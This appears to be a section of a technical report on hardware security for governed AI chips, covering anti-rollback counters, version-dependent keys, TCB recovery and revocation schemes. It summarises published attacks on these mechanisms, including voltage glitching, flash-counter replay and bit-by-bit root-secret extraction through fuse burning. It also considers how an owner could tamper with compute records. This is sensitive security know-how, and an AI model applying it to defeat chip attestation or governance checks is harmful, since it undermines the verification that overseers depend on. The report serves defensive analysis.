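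Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, tried restoring old TPM data on nine machines. They copied the contents of the flash chip, changed the TPM's records (for example by entering a wrong PIN), wrote the old contents back and restarted. Seven machines detected the old data and reset the TPM. The other two, both AMD desktops, accepted it, and the count of failed attempts returned to its earlier value. A minimum firmware version kept in the same storage would also revert.

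Some flash chips include a *replay-protected monotonic counter* to prevent this. The processor and the flash chip share a secret key, and the processor stores the current count in its encrypted records. At start-up, it reads the count from the flash chip and checks that the reply carries a valid code made with the key. If the owner has restored old records, the two counts differ.

Werling and colleagues got past it in two ways, using a small circuit board between the processor and the flash chip:

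- On an AMD laptop, the board blocked the command to increase the counter and reported success. AMD's processor never asked for the new count, so it didn't notice. AMD should be able to fix this with firmware, though the fix itself will need fuses or something similar to stop owners from reinstalling the old version.
- On an Intel laptop with a Winbond flash chip, a brief disturbance of the flash chip's supply voltage made it leak a key, after which the board could forge any count. With the right settings the leak takes about a second. Only new silicon can repair the flash chip, and because Intel's processor reused the same value to set up the key at every boot, one extraction was enough for that machine.

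On the AMD laptop, the attack cut the worst-case time for guessing a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours. Winbond said it was evaluating the problem and possibly a silicon revision, but neither Winbond nor AMD had committed to a fix.

The researchers found no product that uses these flash counters for firmware versions. On the chips they tested, the counter returns to 0 after 4,294,967,295. This flaw would matter more in such a product, because every old version would become acceptable again. Reaching the limit took about four weeks of continuous increases on a Winbond chip and about six on the others. Macronix, one of the manufacturers, dismissed the problem because reaching the limit would take about 680 years at the minimum update interval, but an attacker who can send valid commands has no reason to keep to that interval.

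External counters also complicate repairs. When the flash chip in the researchers' Framework laptop failed, they couldn't replace it, because the processor would accept only the old chip's key. The only repair Framework offered was a new main board.

Some counters reset by design. Android requires storage that reveals tampering by the operating system, but it also instructs phone makers to reset the minimum versions to zero when someone with physical access unlocks the bootloader, which erases the user's data. This is fine for a counter that protects the owner from other people. Caliptra's minimum, in contrast, stays in force even when the device changes owners.

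### Physical attacks on fuses

An owner with physical access to the chip can attack a fuse counter while the chip updates or reads it. The owner may be able to disrupt the electrical conditions needed to burn a fuse, which would keep the counter at its old value. A well-timed fault during a read can also make the chip load a wrong value or skip the comparison with the firmware version.

Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from the fuse memory of its RP2350, a cheap microcontroller also used in the usbliter8 attack. Its *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries, all of which needed physical access to the chip. One exploited the circuit that reads security settings from the fuses just after a reset. Muench, Cullen and colleagues later documented five attacks, including one that used a laser. The contestants were trying to read a secret rather than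 lower a version number, but similar attacks could matter for rollback protection because a chip also has to read its minimum firmware version from fuses.

Changing a setting was enough to block one of these attacks, but Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* reported that the fuse-reading attack had no fix yet and that fixing it would probably require a later version of the chip. The conference talk *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* covers the defences in that later version.

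An attacker may not need to tamper with the counter. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) disturbed the supply voltage of Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip used in Tesla's driver-assistance computer and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system. This re-enabled a hidden bootloader and bypassed all of the chip's boot security. They warned that an attacker could install a small hardware implant to do the same during normal operation.

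The main benefit of a fuse counter to the defender is that all these attacks require work on each device. The microcontroller on Werling and colleagues' board costs only about $5, but they also had to remove the flash chip from each laptop and build a second version of the board because the first was unreliable on the Intel machine. In an AI data centre with thousands of identical boards, an attacker would need to do that engineering only once.

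In the invented example of 10,000 chips, a complete patch raised the cost of attacking each additional chip from $50 to $20,000. Suppose an implant that defeats the counter costs $450 per chip in parts and labour. The owner can then restore the old firmware and use the original attack for $500 per chip, or $5 million for all 10,000. That is ten times the cost without a counter, but far below the $200 million expected from a complete patch. An inspector who opened the machines could at least see the implants.

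### What a counter costs the defender

Once a chip has raised its minimum firmware version, nobody can lower it. If the new release turns out to be unstable, the manufacturer has to write another with at least the same version number, and owners have to run the unstable one until it arrives. Data-centre operators therefore have a legitimate reason to wait before they let a new release burn fuses. An outside observer would find it hard to tell whether an operator who waits three months is being careful or stalling with hostile intent.

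An attacker who can write to the counter can also raise it too far. MITRE warns that this can block future upgrades, and a chip whose installed firmware is now below the minimum won't start. On DRIVE, the start-up software can lock the fuses before it hands control to the operating system, to prevent this. If someone burned all 32 fuses across a fleet, the manufacturer could get the chips working again by labelling its next release version 32, but it would have no fuses left to block firmware with flaws found later.

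Caliptra has another fuse that disables the anti-rollback check entirely. Engineers need it during development, but CHIPS Alliance says manufacturers must never burn it on production devices and recommends an extra check in the boot ROM to enforce this. Without that extra check, an owner who found a way to burn the fuse would permanently disable anti-rollback protection.

Even without accidents or attacks, the steps can run out. A manufacturer that raised the minimum every month would use up 32 fuses in under three years and 128 in under eleven. Raising it only for serious flaws makes them last much longer, and CHIPS Alliance expects exhaustion to be rare. Once the fuses run out, the chip still refuses firmware below the highest number. But any later patch has the same number as the release it fixes, so the owner can go back to the unpatched version.

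## Keys that change with the firmware version

An anti-rollback counter keeps old firmware off a chip, but it doesn't invalidate a key that somebody copied while the old firmware was running. The thief can use that key to sign attestations on a laptop for years after the owner installs the patch. AMD's early server processors had this problem because the endorsement keys that researchers extracted in 2019 never changed.

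Those researchers proposed making the key depend on the firmware version. The new key must be available to the new firmware but not to anyone who broke the old firmware. Chip makers can do this with a chain of hashes.

### The one-way chain

A hash function H is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose that version numbers run from 0 to 255. The chip's *root secret*, a random value that differs from chip to chip and sits in its fuses, serves as S_255, the secret for the highest version. Each lower secret is the hash of the one above it:

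S_v = H(S_(v+1)).

At start-up, the boot ROM checks the firmware's signature, reads the version number v from the signed header and hashes the root secret 255 − v times. It gives the result, S_v, to the firmware and locks the root secret until the next restart. Version 5 therefore receives the root secret hashed 250 times, and version 6 receives it hashed 249 times. Version 6 can hash S_6 once more to get S_5, but version 5 can't get S_6 from S_5 without reversing the hash. The chip derives a signing key from S_v, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to this chip and this version.

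Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in version 5 to read S_5, and the manufacturer then fixes the flaw in version 6. The attacker can hash S_5 repeatedly to get S_4 down to S_0, and so get the signing keys for all six versions, but can't compute S_6 from these secrets. Reinstalling version 5 on a patched chip doesn't help, because the boot ROM will only release S_5 again.

| Attestation | Should a verifier accept it? |
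|---|---|
| Signed with the version 6 key | Yes |
| Signed with the version 5 key, states version 5 | No, since it may come from an unpatched chip or from the thief's laptop |
| Signed with the version 5 key, states version 6 | No, since the certificate ties that key to version 5 |
| Signed with the version 5 key, dated before the break | Only if the verifier received it at the time, since the thief can write any date |

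An attestation that arrived before the break was published is still doubtful if the attacker had already found the flaw. The new key protects nobody until verifiers reject the old one. A verifier that keeps accepting version 5 for the sake of customers who haven't updated will also accept forgeries.

### How AMD, Intel and DICE derive their keys

AMD introduced a version-specific key with SEV-SNP, the newer form of its encrypted virtualisation, on its third-generation Epyc processors ("Milan"). In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) reverse-engineered the firmware to work out how the key is derived. AMD's version string holds eight numbers, of which four are reserved and the others cover the bootloader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV firmware and the microcode. The chip hashes its secret repeatedly, counting down to the bootloader's number, then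 adds eight zero bytes and hashes again to close off that part of the chain before counting down for the next component. To check an attestation, a customer gives AMD's key server the chip's identifier and the version numbers, and receives the certificate.

Because the components form one chain, an attacker who breaks an old bootloader can compute keys for that bootloader combined with any later component, including microcode that AMD hasn't written yet. Buhren and Krachenfels don't regard this as a vulnerability, because the outdated component has higher privileges than the components whose version numbers the attacker can inflate. But it means that a verifier has to set a separate minimum version for each component.

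Cloud providers can use another signing key. *SoK* (2025) explains that this key comes from a seed that AMD's key service holds. But the chip needs its own version-specific key to receive the provider's key safely, so breaking the chip's key also puts the provider's key at risk.

Intel's SGX protects small programs called *enclaves*. An enclave requests a key from the processor and specifies a version number. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *SGXPECTRE Attacks*, describe how the processor grants requests for the current version or an older one and refuses requests for a newer one. Anati (2016), in *TEE*, a conference talk given for Intel, distinguishes two keys that change with the version. The *sealing key* encrypts data that an enclave stores on disk, and the *provisioning key* proves to Intel that the processor is genuine. In that design, the machine also had an attestation key, which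 it had to register with Intel's server after every firmware update that raised the security version number. A machine that never contacted Intel would have no attestation key for the new version, whereas an AMD chip computes its new key alone.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, uses the firmware's own hash in place of a version number. If U is the root secret and m the firmware image, the chip derives

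K = KDF(U, H(m)),

where KDF is a one-way function for making keys. Changing one byte of the firmware changes K. If an attacker tricks the chip into running malicious firmware, that firmware gets a key of its own which no manufacturer has certified. An attacker who exploits a bug in genuine firmware still gets the genuine key, just as with a version chain.

| | Intel SGX | AMD SEV-SNP | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
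| What changes the key | A higher security version number | A higher security version number | Any change to the firmware |
| Can new firmware reach old keys? | Yes, old sealing keys | Yes, old attestation keys | No |
| Effect of an update with no security fix | None, if the number stays the same | None, if the number stays the same | New key and new certificate |

Buhren and Krachenfels recommended that AMD adopt the DICE approach. They acknowledged that every update, even a harmless one, would then change the key, and that the chip could no longer attest to an older version when a customer needs it to. They couldn't judge how much either drawback would matter to AMD.

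### TCB recovery step by step

A new key is only useful if machines adopt it and verifiers reject the old one. Intel calls the whole procedure *TCB recovery*, after the trusted computing base, the parts that must work for security to hold. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* numbers these recoveries, and the one of February 2026 was number 21. A recovery goes roughly as follows:

1. Intel fixes the flaw and raises the version number of the affected component, which may be the microcode, a start-up module, the software module behind TDX or one of Intel's own enclaves.
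2. The operator installs the update. Some updates need a new BIOS from the board maker. Others can load while the server is running, but the operator then has to shut down every enclave, run an instruction that raises the version number, and start the enclaves again.
3. If the microcode's version number has risen, the processor derives new keys. The operator fetches new certificates from Intel.
4. Intel publishes signed reference data listing which version numbers are up to date.
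5. Verifiers download the reference data and stop trusting machines that fall short.

A server can run the corrected microcode and still fail attestation if the operator hasn't finished step 2. Intel can also get step 4 wrong, as it did in recovery 19 in 2025. The reference data required a BIOS update for several processor families when microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Intel corrected the data that August, and infrastructure providers then had to fetch certificates again.

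In step 5, verifiers can largely decide when to enforce a recovery. Intel warns that enforcing it at once could cut off a large share of a service's users, so it supports grace periods. By default, its server sends the new reference data 12 months after disclosure, but a verifier can request it from the first day. An operator can also download the old data the day before the new data appears and keep using it until it expires, which Intel says typically takes 30 days. These delays are reasonable for a cloud business whose customers want uninterrupted service. A government checking governed AI chips would have to request the newest data itself, because an operator who supplied the data could pick the older set.

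Besides a yes or no, a verifier may learn that a fully patched processor needs a different configuration, for instance because hyper-threading (running two threads on one core) is on. Intel's data can't show whether the enclave's program contains the software fixes that some flaws require.

Processors eventually stop passing attestation even if nobody has broken them. Once Intel stops servicing a product, it no longer looks for flaws in that product, and according to Intel, the product gets no positive attestation result from the next recovery on. A treaty that required a positive result would in effect let the manufacturer decide when the hardware must be retired.

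### Data encrypted before the patch

TCB recovery gives the chip new keys, but it does much less to protect data that an enclave has already encrypted under the old keys, as Chen and colleagues showed with SgxPectre.

Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and starting them early. The researchers trained this predictor from outside the enclave, so that the processor briefly ran the wrong instructions inside it. The processor discarded the results when it detected the error, but the instructions had already loaded memory at an address that depended on a secret. By timing later memory accesses, the researchers could identify the address and recover the secret. They used this method to read the sealing key of the *quoting enclave*, the Intel program that signs attestations. With that key, they could decrypt the stored file that held the attestation key.

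Intel released a microcode update that stopped the attack, and its attestation service began to flag processors without the update. Somebody with a stolen attestation key could still produce a valid signature, but the service would mark it as coming from an outdated processor, so attestation recovered reasonably well.

The update did not protect files that enclaves had already sealed, which were still encrypted under the old sealing key. The patched processor can still derive that key so that the owner keeps access to the data, but anyone who stole the key can decrypt the files on another computer. Encrypting the files again under the new key protects only what the enclave writes from then on, because the attacker may have already copied the old files. The owner can change a password that was in a copied file, but can't make an AI model's weights secret again.

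A stolen sealing key also lets an attacker forge data. In *SGAxe* (2020), van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin recovered an enclave's sealing key from a fully updated machine, then opened the enclave's stored data, altered it and sealed it again. SGX had no way to detect the change. If a governed AI chip kept a sealed record of how much computing it had done, a hostile owner could use the same method to lower the total before installing the patch. The new firmware would derive the old key, verify the seal and continue counting from the false total.

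SGX offers a stricter option that ties the sealing key to the exact program, so a new version can't open the old version's files. That would block both the forged record and the genuine one. A regulator would probably do better to keep its own copy of the total and compare the record with it.

### When the attacker reaches the top of the chain

The chain protects newer versions from someone who has an older secret. It gives no protection if the attacker obtains the root secret or S_255, because every other secret, including those for future patches, can be computed from either one by hashing.

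Buhren and Krachenfels attacked AMD's Epyc processors without reading any fuses. They replaced AMD's public key on the flash chip with their own and signed their own firmware with it. They then soldered two wires to the connection between the processor and its voltage regulator and attached a small microcontroller. Just as the security processor's boot ROM was comparing the false key's hash with the stored one, the microcontroller made the regulator lower the voltage and immediately raise it again. If this disrupted the comparison in the right way, the processor accepted the false key.

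Most attempts failed, so the microcontroller reset the machine and tried again, about 1,100 times an hour. Once the researchers had tuned the timing, the attack succeeded after an average of 13.5 minutes on a first-generation Epyc and 46.5 minutes on a third-generation one. The microcontroller cost about $30 and a programmer for the flash chip about $12.

The researchers gave their firmware the version number 255. Because the boot ROM had accepted their signature, it provided the secrets for the highest version, and from these they computed the third-generation chip's signing key for every possible combination of versions. As proof, they signed the title of their paper and published the signatures, which anyone could check against AMD's certificates. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

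The attack succeeded without breaking the hash function, because AMD's chain depends on a number in the firmware's header, and whoever controls the signature check can write any number there. With DICE, the boot ROM would have mixed the hash of the researchers' own firmware into the key, making the key useless to them unless they could also disturb that step.

The number of chips an owner has to attack depends on what verifiers check. If a verifier accepts any genuine AMD chip, one extracted secret is enough for a whole data centre, as in the memory-bus attacks. If a government keeps a register of chips and expects attestations from each one, the owner has to repeat the attack on every chip whose attestations they want to forge. For 10,000 third-generation chips, the average waiting time adds up to 7,750 hours, or about a month with ten set-ups running day and night. Soldering would take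 additional time, as would tuning if it differs from chip to chip.

### The same secret, by software alone

AMD excludes physical attacks from what SEV-SNP promises, so it could treat the 2021 result as out of scope. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, removed the need for physical access on Milan processors. They ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw in how the boot ROM decrypts firmware. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 with almost no detail. Newer firmware blocks this step, but the boot ROM has no rollback protection, so an attacker who controls the server's software can reinstall the old firmware.

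From there they went for the root secret. AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses that hold it, but had not stopped software from burning them. One of their two methods burns a new public key into the chip, which then accepts malicious firmware with a high version number. The other recovers the secret one bit at a time:

1. Order the chip to burn one fuse of the secret, which sets that bit to 1.
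2. Restart the machine and look at its attestation key.
3. If the key has changed, the bit was 0 before. If the key is the same, the bit was already 1.
4. Repeat for all 256 bits.

By the end, every bit is a 1 and the chip can no longer derive its original keys, but the attacker can compute them anywhere. If a server takes five minutes to restart, the extraction takes about 21 hours, and an owner could run it on thousands of machines at once.

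AMD's notice about the initial exploit, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, calls it a legacy attack that AMD had mitigated in 2021. AMD told the researchers that its internal expert saw no need for action on the fuses, because the attack depended on a vulnerability that was already public. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, also stresses that the key derivation was not at fault. That is true, but AMD adopted version-specific keys to keep a break of old firmware from endangering new versions, and on Milan they fail to do so.

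Shen and Qin suggest that future chips block writes to these fuses and stop accepting custom public keys. AMD sometimes hardens its products against attacks it considers out of scope. For example, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware from December 2025 to protect against another attack on the security processor that requires physical access.

### The claim about Intel's fuse keys

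In August 2024 Mark Ermolov of the Russian security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted the root provisioning key from an Intel processor. The work took several years, according to heise's *Intel encryption technology SGX*. He said the root sealing key was compromised as well. Every key that SGX derives is based on these two.

Intel replied that the danger was much smaller than it sounded. In *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, Lauverjat explains that the microcode had failed to clear the keys from an internal buffer, but that the copies Ermolov read were still encrypted. Ermolov didn't have the *global wrapping key* that decrypts them, which is built into the processor's circuitry. Lauverjat says Ermolov and Intel agree on this. The affected SGX processors were discontinued low-end models called Gemini Lake. Lauverjat's company had built products on SGX and had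 a reason to be reassuring, but he also concedes that the damage to the safety margin is permanent, since nobody can change fused keys. The wrapping key is the same in every chip made from the same production mask, so anyone who extracts it can decrypt every root key already copied from those chips.

Root secrets can also leak from the manufacturer. To certify a key that a chip will derive after a future update, the manufacturer must either know something about the chip's secret or communicate with the chip again. Intel keeps no record of the root sealing key, according to van Schaik and colleagues. But its registration service for multi-processor servers stores provisioning root keys and uses them to compute the public halves of later keys. Anyone who stole such a database would break the security of every machine in it without needing physical access.

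### Recovering a chip after its key has leaked

The memory-bus attacks of autumn 2025 raised the question of what to do with a processor whose certification key has leaked. Elod asked on Intel's forum which recovery procedures the company supports, how long they take, and when verifiers would start rejecting the stolen key, but the thread shows no replies. Other responses to the attacks have mostly concerned how to establish where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), for example, is about assuring customers that their protected virtual machine runs in a data centre.

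Anati's account of SGX suggests a partial answer. The leaked key depends on the version number, so raising the number gives the processor a different key, which the thief doesn't have. That should be enough if the thief had the processor only briefly, say before selling it second-hand, and never got the root secret. But an owner who still has the machine and the equipment can extract the new key in the same way as the old one, because no update can repair the memory encryption.

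If the root secret has leaked, a new firmware version does not restore security, and the manufacturer can only revoke the chip. Lauverjat expects that if somebody decrypted the Gemini Lake keys, Intel would revoke those processors through its attestation system, and verifiers would then reject them automatically.

A manufacturer can revoke a single chip only if it knows which chip's key leaked, and Intel's older attestation scheme could make that impossible. The scheme had an anonymous mode, not recommended as the default, in which signatures did not reveal which processor in a large group had made them. Van Schaik and colleagues pointed out that an attacker with one stolen key could then forge attestations for the whole group of millions of processors. Schemes that identify each chip avoid this, but the manufacturer still has to know that a key was stolen before it can revoke it.

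## Revocation lists for devices and keys known to be broken

*Revocation* means getting others to stop trusting something that is known to be broken. A manufacturer can revoke a single device, a key that many devices share, or a firmware version, and the effect on innocent owners is very different in each case.

*Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook, describes how pay-television operators broadcast messages that disabled a single numbered smartcard, for example because the subscriber hadn't paid. Android phone makers used to install the same attestation key, called a *batch key*, in many phones, so revoking a key leaked from one phone could stop all the others that shared it from attesting. Intel's TCB recovery revokes a firmware version, which affects every machine still running it, but owners can make their machines trusted again by installing the patch.

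A revocation message sent to a smartcard works only if the card receives and obeys it, so a hostile owner who controls the set-top box could try to filter it out. Revocation is harder to evade when another party enforces it, such as a server that rejects the device's attestation or a publisher whose discs the device can no longer decrypt.

### What the verifier has to know

A verifier can use a *deny list* of things to reject, an *allow list* of things to accept, or certificates that expire quickly unless the issuer renews them.

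| Method | What the verifier needs | Effect of old information | What happens offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny list | Every revoked device, key or version | It accepts anything revoked since its last download | Checks continue, but miss more revocations as time passes |
| Allow list | Every device it should trust | It rejects new devices and still accepts recently revoked ones | Checks continue for devices already listed |
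| Short-lived certificates | The issuer's public key and the correct time | A wrong clock may let expired certificates pass | The verifier can carry on, but a device that can't reach the issuer soon fails |

Suppose a manufacturer learns on 1 March that a thief has a device's key. A verifier that downloads the deny list every day will reject the key by 2 March. If the verifier relies only on certificates that last 60 days, and the device renewed its certificate that morning, the thief can keep using the key until 30 April. Verifiers can combine the two methods, so that the deny list blocks the key until its certificate expires.

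All three methods assume that the verifier has not been compromised. Jun (2006), in *Attack of the Clones*, a conference talk for Cryptography Research, warned of "selective amnesia", in which an attacker makes the verifier lose its revocation data or the date. Jun was concerned with products such as printers, which must recognise cloned cartridges without a network connection. He suggested delivering new revocation data with things customers buy anyway.

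He proposed using timestamps signed by the manufacturer to establish the date. Every device stores the latest one it has seen, and whenever two devices communicate, they exchange timestamps and keep the newer. This saves the cost of a battery-powered clock, but an owner can prevent a device's date from advancing by keeping it away from newer timestamps.

### Finding out which key has leaked

According to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, leaked Android keys are discovered through analysis of attestations in use, posts on social media and other public sites, and reports from researchers. Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days, but may take longer if many phones depend on the key or if Google can securely give them new ones. A thief who uses a key sparingly and never publishes it may escape notice.

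Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005) set out two conditions for revoking devices one at a time. Breaking each device must be rare or expensive, and the authority must be able to tell which devices to revoke. A class break violates the first condition, because an attacker whose player is revoked can buy another of the same model and repeat the attack. The authority may then have to revoke the whole model, including honest customers' players.

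Revoking one device forces the attacker to buy a replacement and again pay c, the per-device cost in the earlier formula. If c is $50, the replacement is likely to be the main expense. Jun thought that revoking even 15 percent of clones could ruin an attacker's business, since customers would stop buying an unreliable product. This reasoning doesn't apply to a state that breaks its own chips, because it has no customers.

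### Broadcast encryption

Disc players are hard to revoke because a player may never go online and a disc can't change after it leaves the factory. The publisher therefore has to build the revocation into each new disc. It encrypts the film with a random key K, then stores encrypted copies of K that only unrevoked players can decrypt. This method, called *broadcast encryption*, doesn't depend on a revoked player's cooperation, because none of the player's keys can decrypt any copy of K.

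The most direct method is to give every player its own key and store on every disc one encrypted copy of K for each player that has not been revoked. With about a million players, these copies take up almost 17 MB per disc. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech found a much more compact method, the *subset-difference scheme*, in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*. AACS, the system that protects Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, adopted it.

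The scheme arranges the players as the leaves of a binary tree. It forms groups by taking all players under one branch and leaving out those under a smaller branch inside it. Each group has a key, and the publisher stores one encrypted copy of K per group. With eight players, this works as follows:

- To revoke player 3, the publisher uses one group, everyone except player 3.
- To revoke players 3 and 6, it uses two groups: players 1 to 4 without 3, and players 5 to 8 without 6.
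- To revoke players 1 and 3, it needs three groups: players 5 to 8, player 2 alone, and player 4 alone.

The last case is the worst possible for two revocations. In general, revoking r players takes at most

2r − 1

encrypted copies of K, however many players exist.

A player belongs to too many groups to store a key for each, so it stores a smaller set of *labels* and computes the keys from them. For each branch of the tree, the authority picks a random label and uses a one-way function to derive from it the labels for the smaller branches below. The key for "everyone under branch A except those under branch B" is computed from the label for B that was derived from A's label.

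Player 3 must be able to compute the label of any branch that doesn't contain player 3, and no others. For the whole tree, it therefore receives the labels of three branches: players 5 to 8, players 1 and 2, and player 4. It can work downwards from these to every smaller branch inside them. It can't work upwards, so it never learns the key for "everyone except player 3". It also receives labels for the two smaller branches that contain it, players 1 to 4 and players 3 and 4. If N is the number of players, each one stores

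(log₂ N)²/2 + (log₂ N)/2 + 1

keys, or 7 in this example. The final 1 is a key for the case in which nobody has been revoked.

Naor and colleagues also describe a simpler version, *complete subtree*, in which each group is a whole branch. The table compares the methods for N = 2²⁰ (1,048,576) players and r = 100 revocations.

| | One key per player | Complete subtree | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|---|
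| Encrypted copies of K | 1,048,476 | At most about 1,336 | At most 199 |
| Space at 16 bytes per copy | 16.8 MB | 21.4 kB | 3.2 kB |
| Keys stored in each player | 1 | 21 | 211 |

The disc also needs some space to record which group each copy is for. If the revoked players are scattered at random, fewer copies are needed, about 125 for 100 revocations according to simulations by Naor and colleagues. Either way, the player decrypts only one copy.

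An older system for recordable media had 3 MB for this data on DVD Audio discs, enough to revoke about 10,000 devices. Naor and colleagues calculated that their scheme could revoke 250,000 in the same space, partly because the publisher can exclude all of a manufacturer's players together when they are grouped under one branch.

The AACS authority seems to have used little of this capacity, so disc space evidently did not limit revocation. *SoK* analysed the revocation data on several ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs. The list gained nine ranges with a total of 45 device keys between versions 61 and 70, one range of 1,000 keys between versions 70 and 72, and none between versions 72 and 76.

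### AACS in 2007

Soon after AACS launched, attackers began extracting *title keys*, each of which opens a single film. A forum member called Arnezami then extracted a *processing key*, one of the group keys that a player computes from its stored labels. Because of a quirk in how AACS had chosen these keys for existing discs, this key apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market. A complete set of *device keys*, which are the stored labels, is more valuable to an attacker because it opens any disc the player can play until the authority revokes it.

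Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* describes the 2007 revocation of leaked AACS player keys. The first discs to exclude those keys were due in shops about three months after the first of the keys appeared online. Much of the delay came from the licence agreement, which gave player manufacturers ninety days' notice to update their products before their keys stopped working. Customers who got the new discs a few days early found that the leaked keys did not work on them.

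Before the official release date, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, ended the recovery by updating its product to open the new discs. It had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority revoked all the known ones. The authority could identify the player by examining SlySoft's program, but it would have to wait another ninety days before discs could exclude the new key.

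Freedom to Tinker estimated that even with a better contract, making and shipping discs would take at least several weeks. If attackers publish a new key every T days and revocation takes D days, new discs are secure for at most T − D days in each round. If D is 90, an attacker who releases one key every three months leaves no secure period, and four keys in reserve last about a year. The next key also opens discs released during a secure period, because they were made before that key was revoked.

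### Tracing leaks and deciding whether to act

An attacker can also keep device keys private and offer decryption as a service. Users upload the header of a disc, which contains the encrypted copies of K, and the service returns the title key. The authority can trace such a service by submitting a fake header that only half of all players can open. The response rules out about half the suspects, and the authority repeats the test on the rest. In the ideal case, 20 tests would identify one player among 2²⁰.

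A service that holds keys from several players can give misleading answers, and one that serves only trusted friends may never receive a fake header. Tracing still works against some of these evasions, because the authority can often find a header the service can't open, even if it never learns exactly whose keys the service holds.

AACS also planned to trace players through the films they decrypted. Segments about a second long would come in several versions, and each player's keys would decrypt only one version of each segment. Independent Security Evaluators doubted that this would work well. With the suggested settings, the authority needed four to six films from the same player to identify it, so a pirate could avoid identification by buying a new player every few films. A pirate could also cut the marked segments, losing perhaps 10 to 30 seconds of a feature film.

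Even after a successful trace, revocation may do more harm than good. Suppose an attacker holds one player's device keys and publishes title keys for a few films each week. If the authority revokes the player, the attacker has no reason to keep the device keys secret and can publish them too, which lets anyone decrypt every older disc. The authority may prefer to tolerate a slow leak, and an attacker who understands this can publish just slowly enough to avoid revocation. This dilemma exists because old discs can't be changed, whereas a verifier that checks a fresh attestation each time can reject a stolen key at once.

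### Updatable code on the disc

In a 2005 analysis, Independent Security Evaluators had already concluded that key revocation was not enough for AACS. The firm recommended adding Cryptography Research's scheme, which put a security program on every disc. If attackers broke a whole model of player, the program on the next film's disc could patch that model's firmware or demand an authorisation code, so honest owners could keep using their players.

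The evaluators admitted that each program would protect a film for only a limited time. An attacker who extracted a player's keys and imitated the player perfectly in software would defeat the scheme entirely. They thought such an attack extremely unlikely against a carefully designed player, because the program could test details such as the timing of the disc drive.

SlySoft's reserve keys support the view that revocation alone was too weak. It's less clear that code on the disc would have restored security for long. Attackers would have had to work harder on each film, but they could have studied every new program on hardware they owned.

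### The HDCP master key

Revocation can fail completely if an attacker steals the secret used to calculate all device keys. HDCP encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. In its first version, each device has a public 40-bit identifier with exactly 20 ones and a set of private keys that the licensing body calculates from a secret table. New discs can carry a list of revoked identifiers, and players refuse to send protected video to the listed devices.

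In September 2010 somebody published the secret table behind HDCP, called the *master key*, and Intel, which had developed the system, confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone could now calculate working private keys for any identifier. Each identifier has 40 bits, of which 20 are 1s, so there are about 138 billion possible identifiers. A pirate whose identifier appears on the revocation list can easily switch to another. An allow list would not stop this either, because the pirate could calculate an approved television's keys and impersonate it.

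With AACS, attackers had to extract new keys from a player after each revocation. The HDCP leak made even that unnecessary. The equivalent for attestation would be the theft of the private key that signs device certificates. Android's deny list has a reason code for this, but revoking that key also invalidates the certificate of every uncompromised device that depends on it.

### The cost of anonymous revocation

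Intel's older, anonymous SGX attestation scheme, EPID, ran into a different problem. Because a signature doesn't show which processor made it, the verifier can't look up a serial number on a deny list. Intel therefore keeps three lists:

- The group list revokes every processor in a group.
- The private-key list holds keys that have leaked in full. The verifier tests whether any of them could have made the signature in front of it.
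- The signature list covers compromised processors whose keys Intel doesn't have. It contains signatures known to come from them, and every honest processor must prove, entry by entry, that it didn't make those signatures.

*SoK* measured these checks using Intel's own software. Each entry on the signature list added about 5 milliseconds for the processor proving itself and 3 milliseconds for the verifier. Each entry on the private-key list added only 0.4 milliseconds, all of it for the verifier. Checking time grows in proportion to the length of the list, whereas an AACS player decrypts one copy of K no matter how many others are revoked.

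An attacker could make attestation uselessly slow by getting many keys added to the revocation list. With 720,000 entries at 5 milliseconds each, a processor would need an hour to complete attestation. *SoK* assumes that the attacker buys processors at $50 each, for a total of $36 million, and extracts and publishes their keys. This would slow down every machine in the group, which probably contains millions.

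The estimate is weak because, according to the paper, fully leaked keys belong on the private-key list, where 720,000 entries would take the verifier just under five minutes. The attacker could cause the hour's delay only if Intel recognised signatures from all those processors without finding their keys. Even five minutes would still be too slow for many services. Intel could move the honest processors to a new group, but that requires a firmware update, which can take months to reach them.

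### Android's change to short-lived keys

Google has repaired Android's revocation system by replacing keys installed in the factory. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) described an earlier improvement, a single online deny list that marks each bad key as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended. The list made revocation easier to check, but many phones still depended on the same batch key.

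Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, introduced *remote key provisioning*, which works as follows:

1. Each phone generates its own permanent key pair. The manufacturer copies only the public key and uploads it to Google, so there is no private key for the factory to leak.
2. When the phone goes online, it generates separate attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs the request with its permanent private key.
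3. Google checks the request and issues certificates that generally last up to two months.
4. The phone asks for more when these expire or it runs out of keys.

Google can now refuse certificates to phones running software it knows to be compromised, and the phones can get certificates again once they are patched. It can also revoke one phone without affecting others. However, a phone that stays offline too long can no longer provide the attestation that some apps require.

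An attacker who breaks a phone's secure hardware might extract its permanent key and request certificates in its name, so Android Developers may be too confident in saying that key leaks affect only the older system. Google can refuse the phone's requests if it knows which phone was broken. But Bires explains that the server checking a phone's identity doesn't see its attestation keys, to prevent Google from connecting an attestation to a particular phone. This protects users' privacy but presumably makes suspicious attestations harder to trace.

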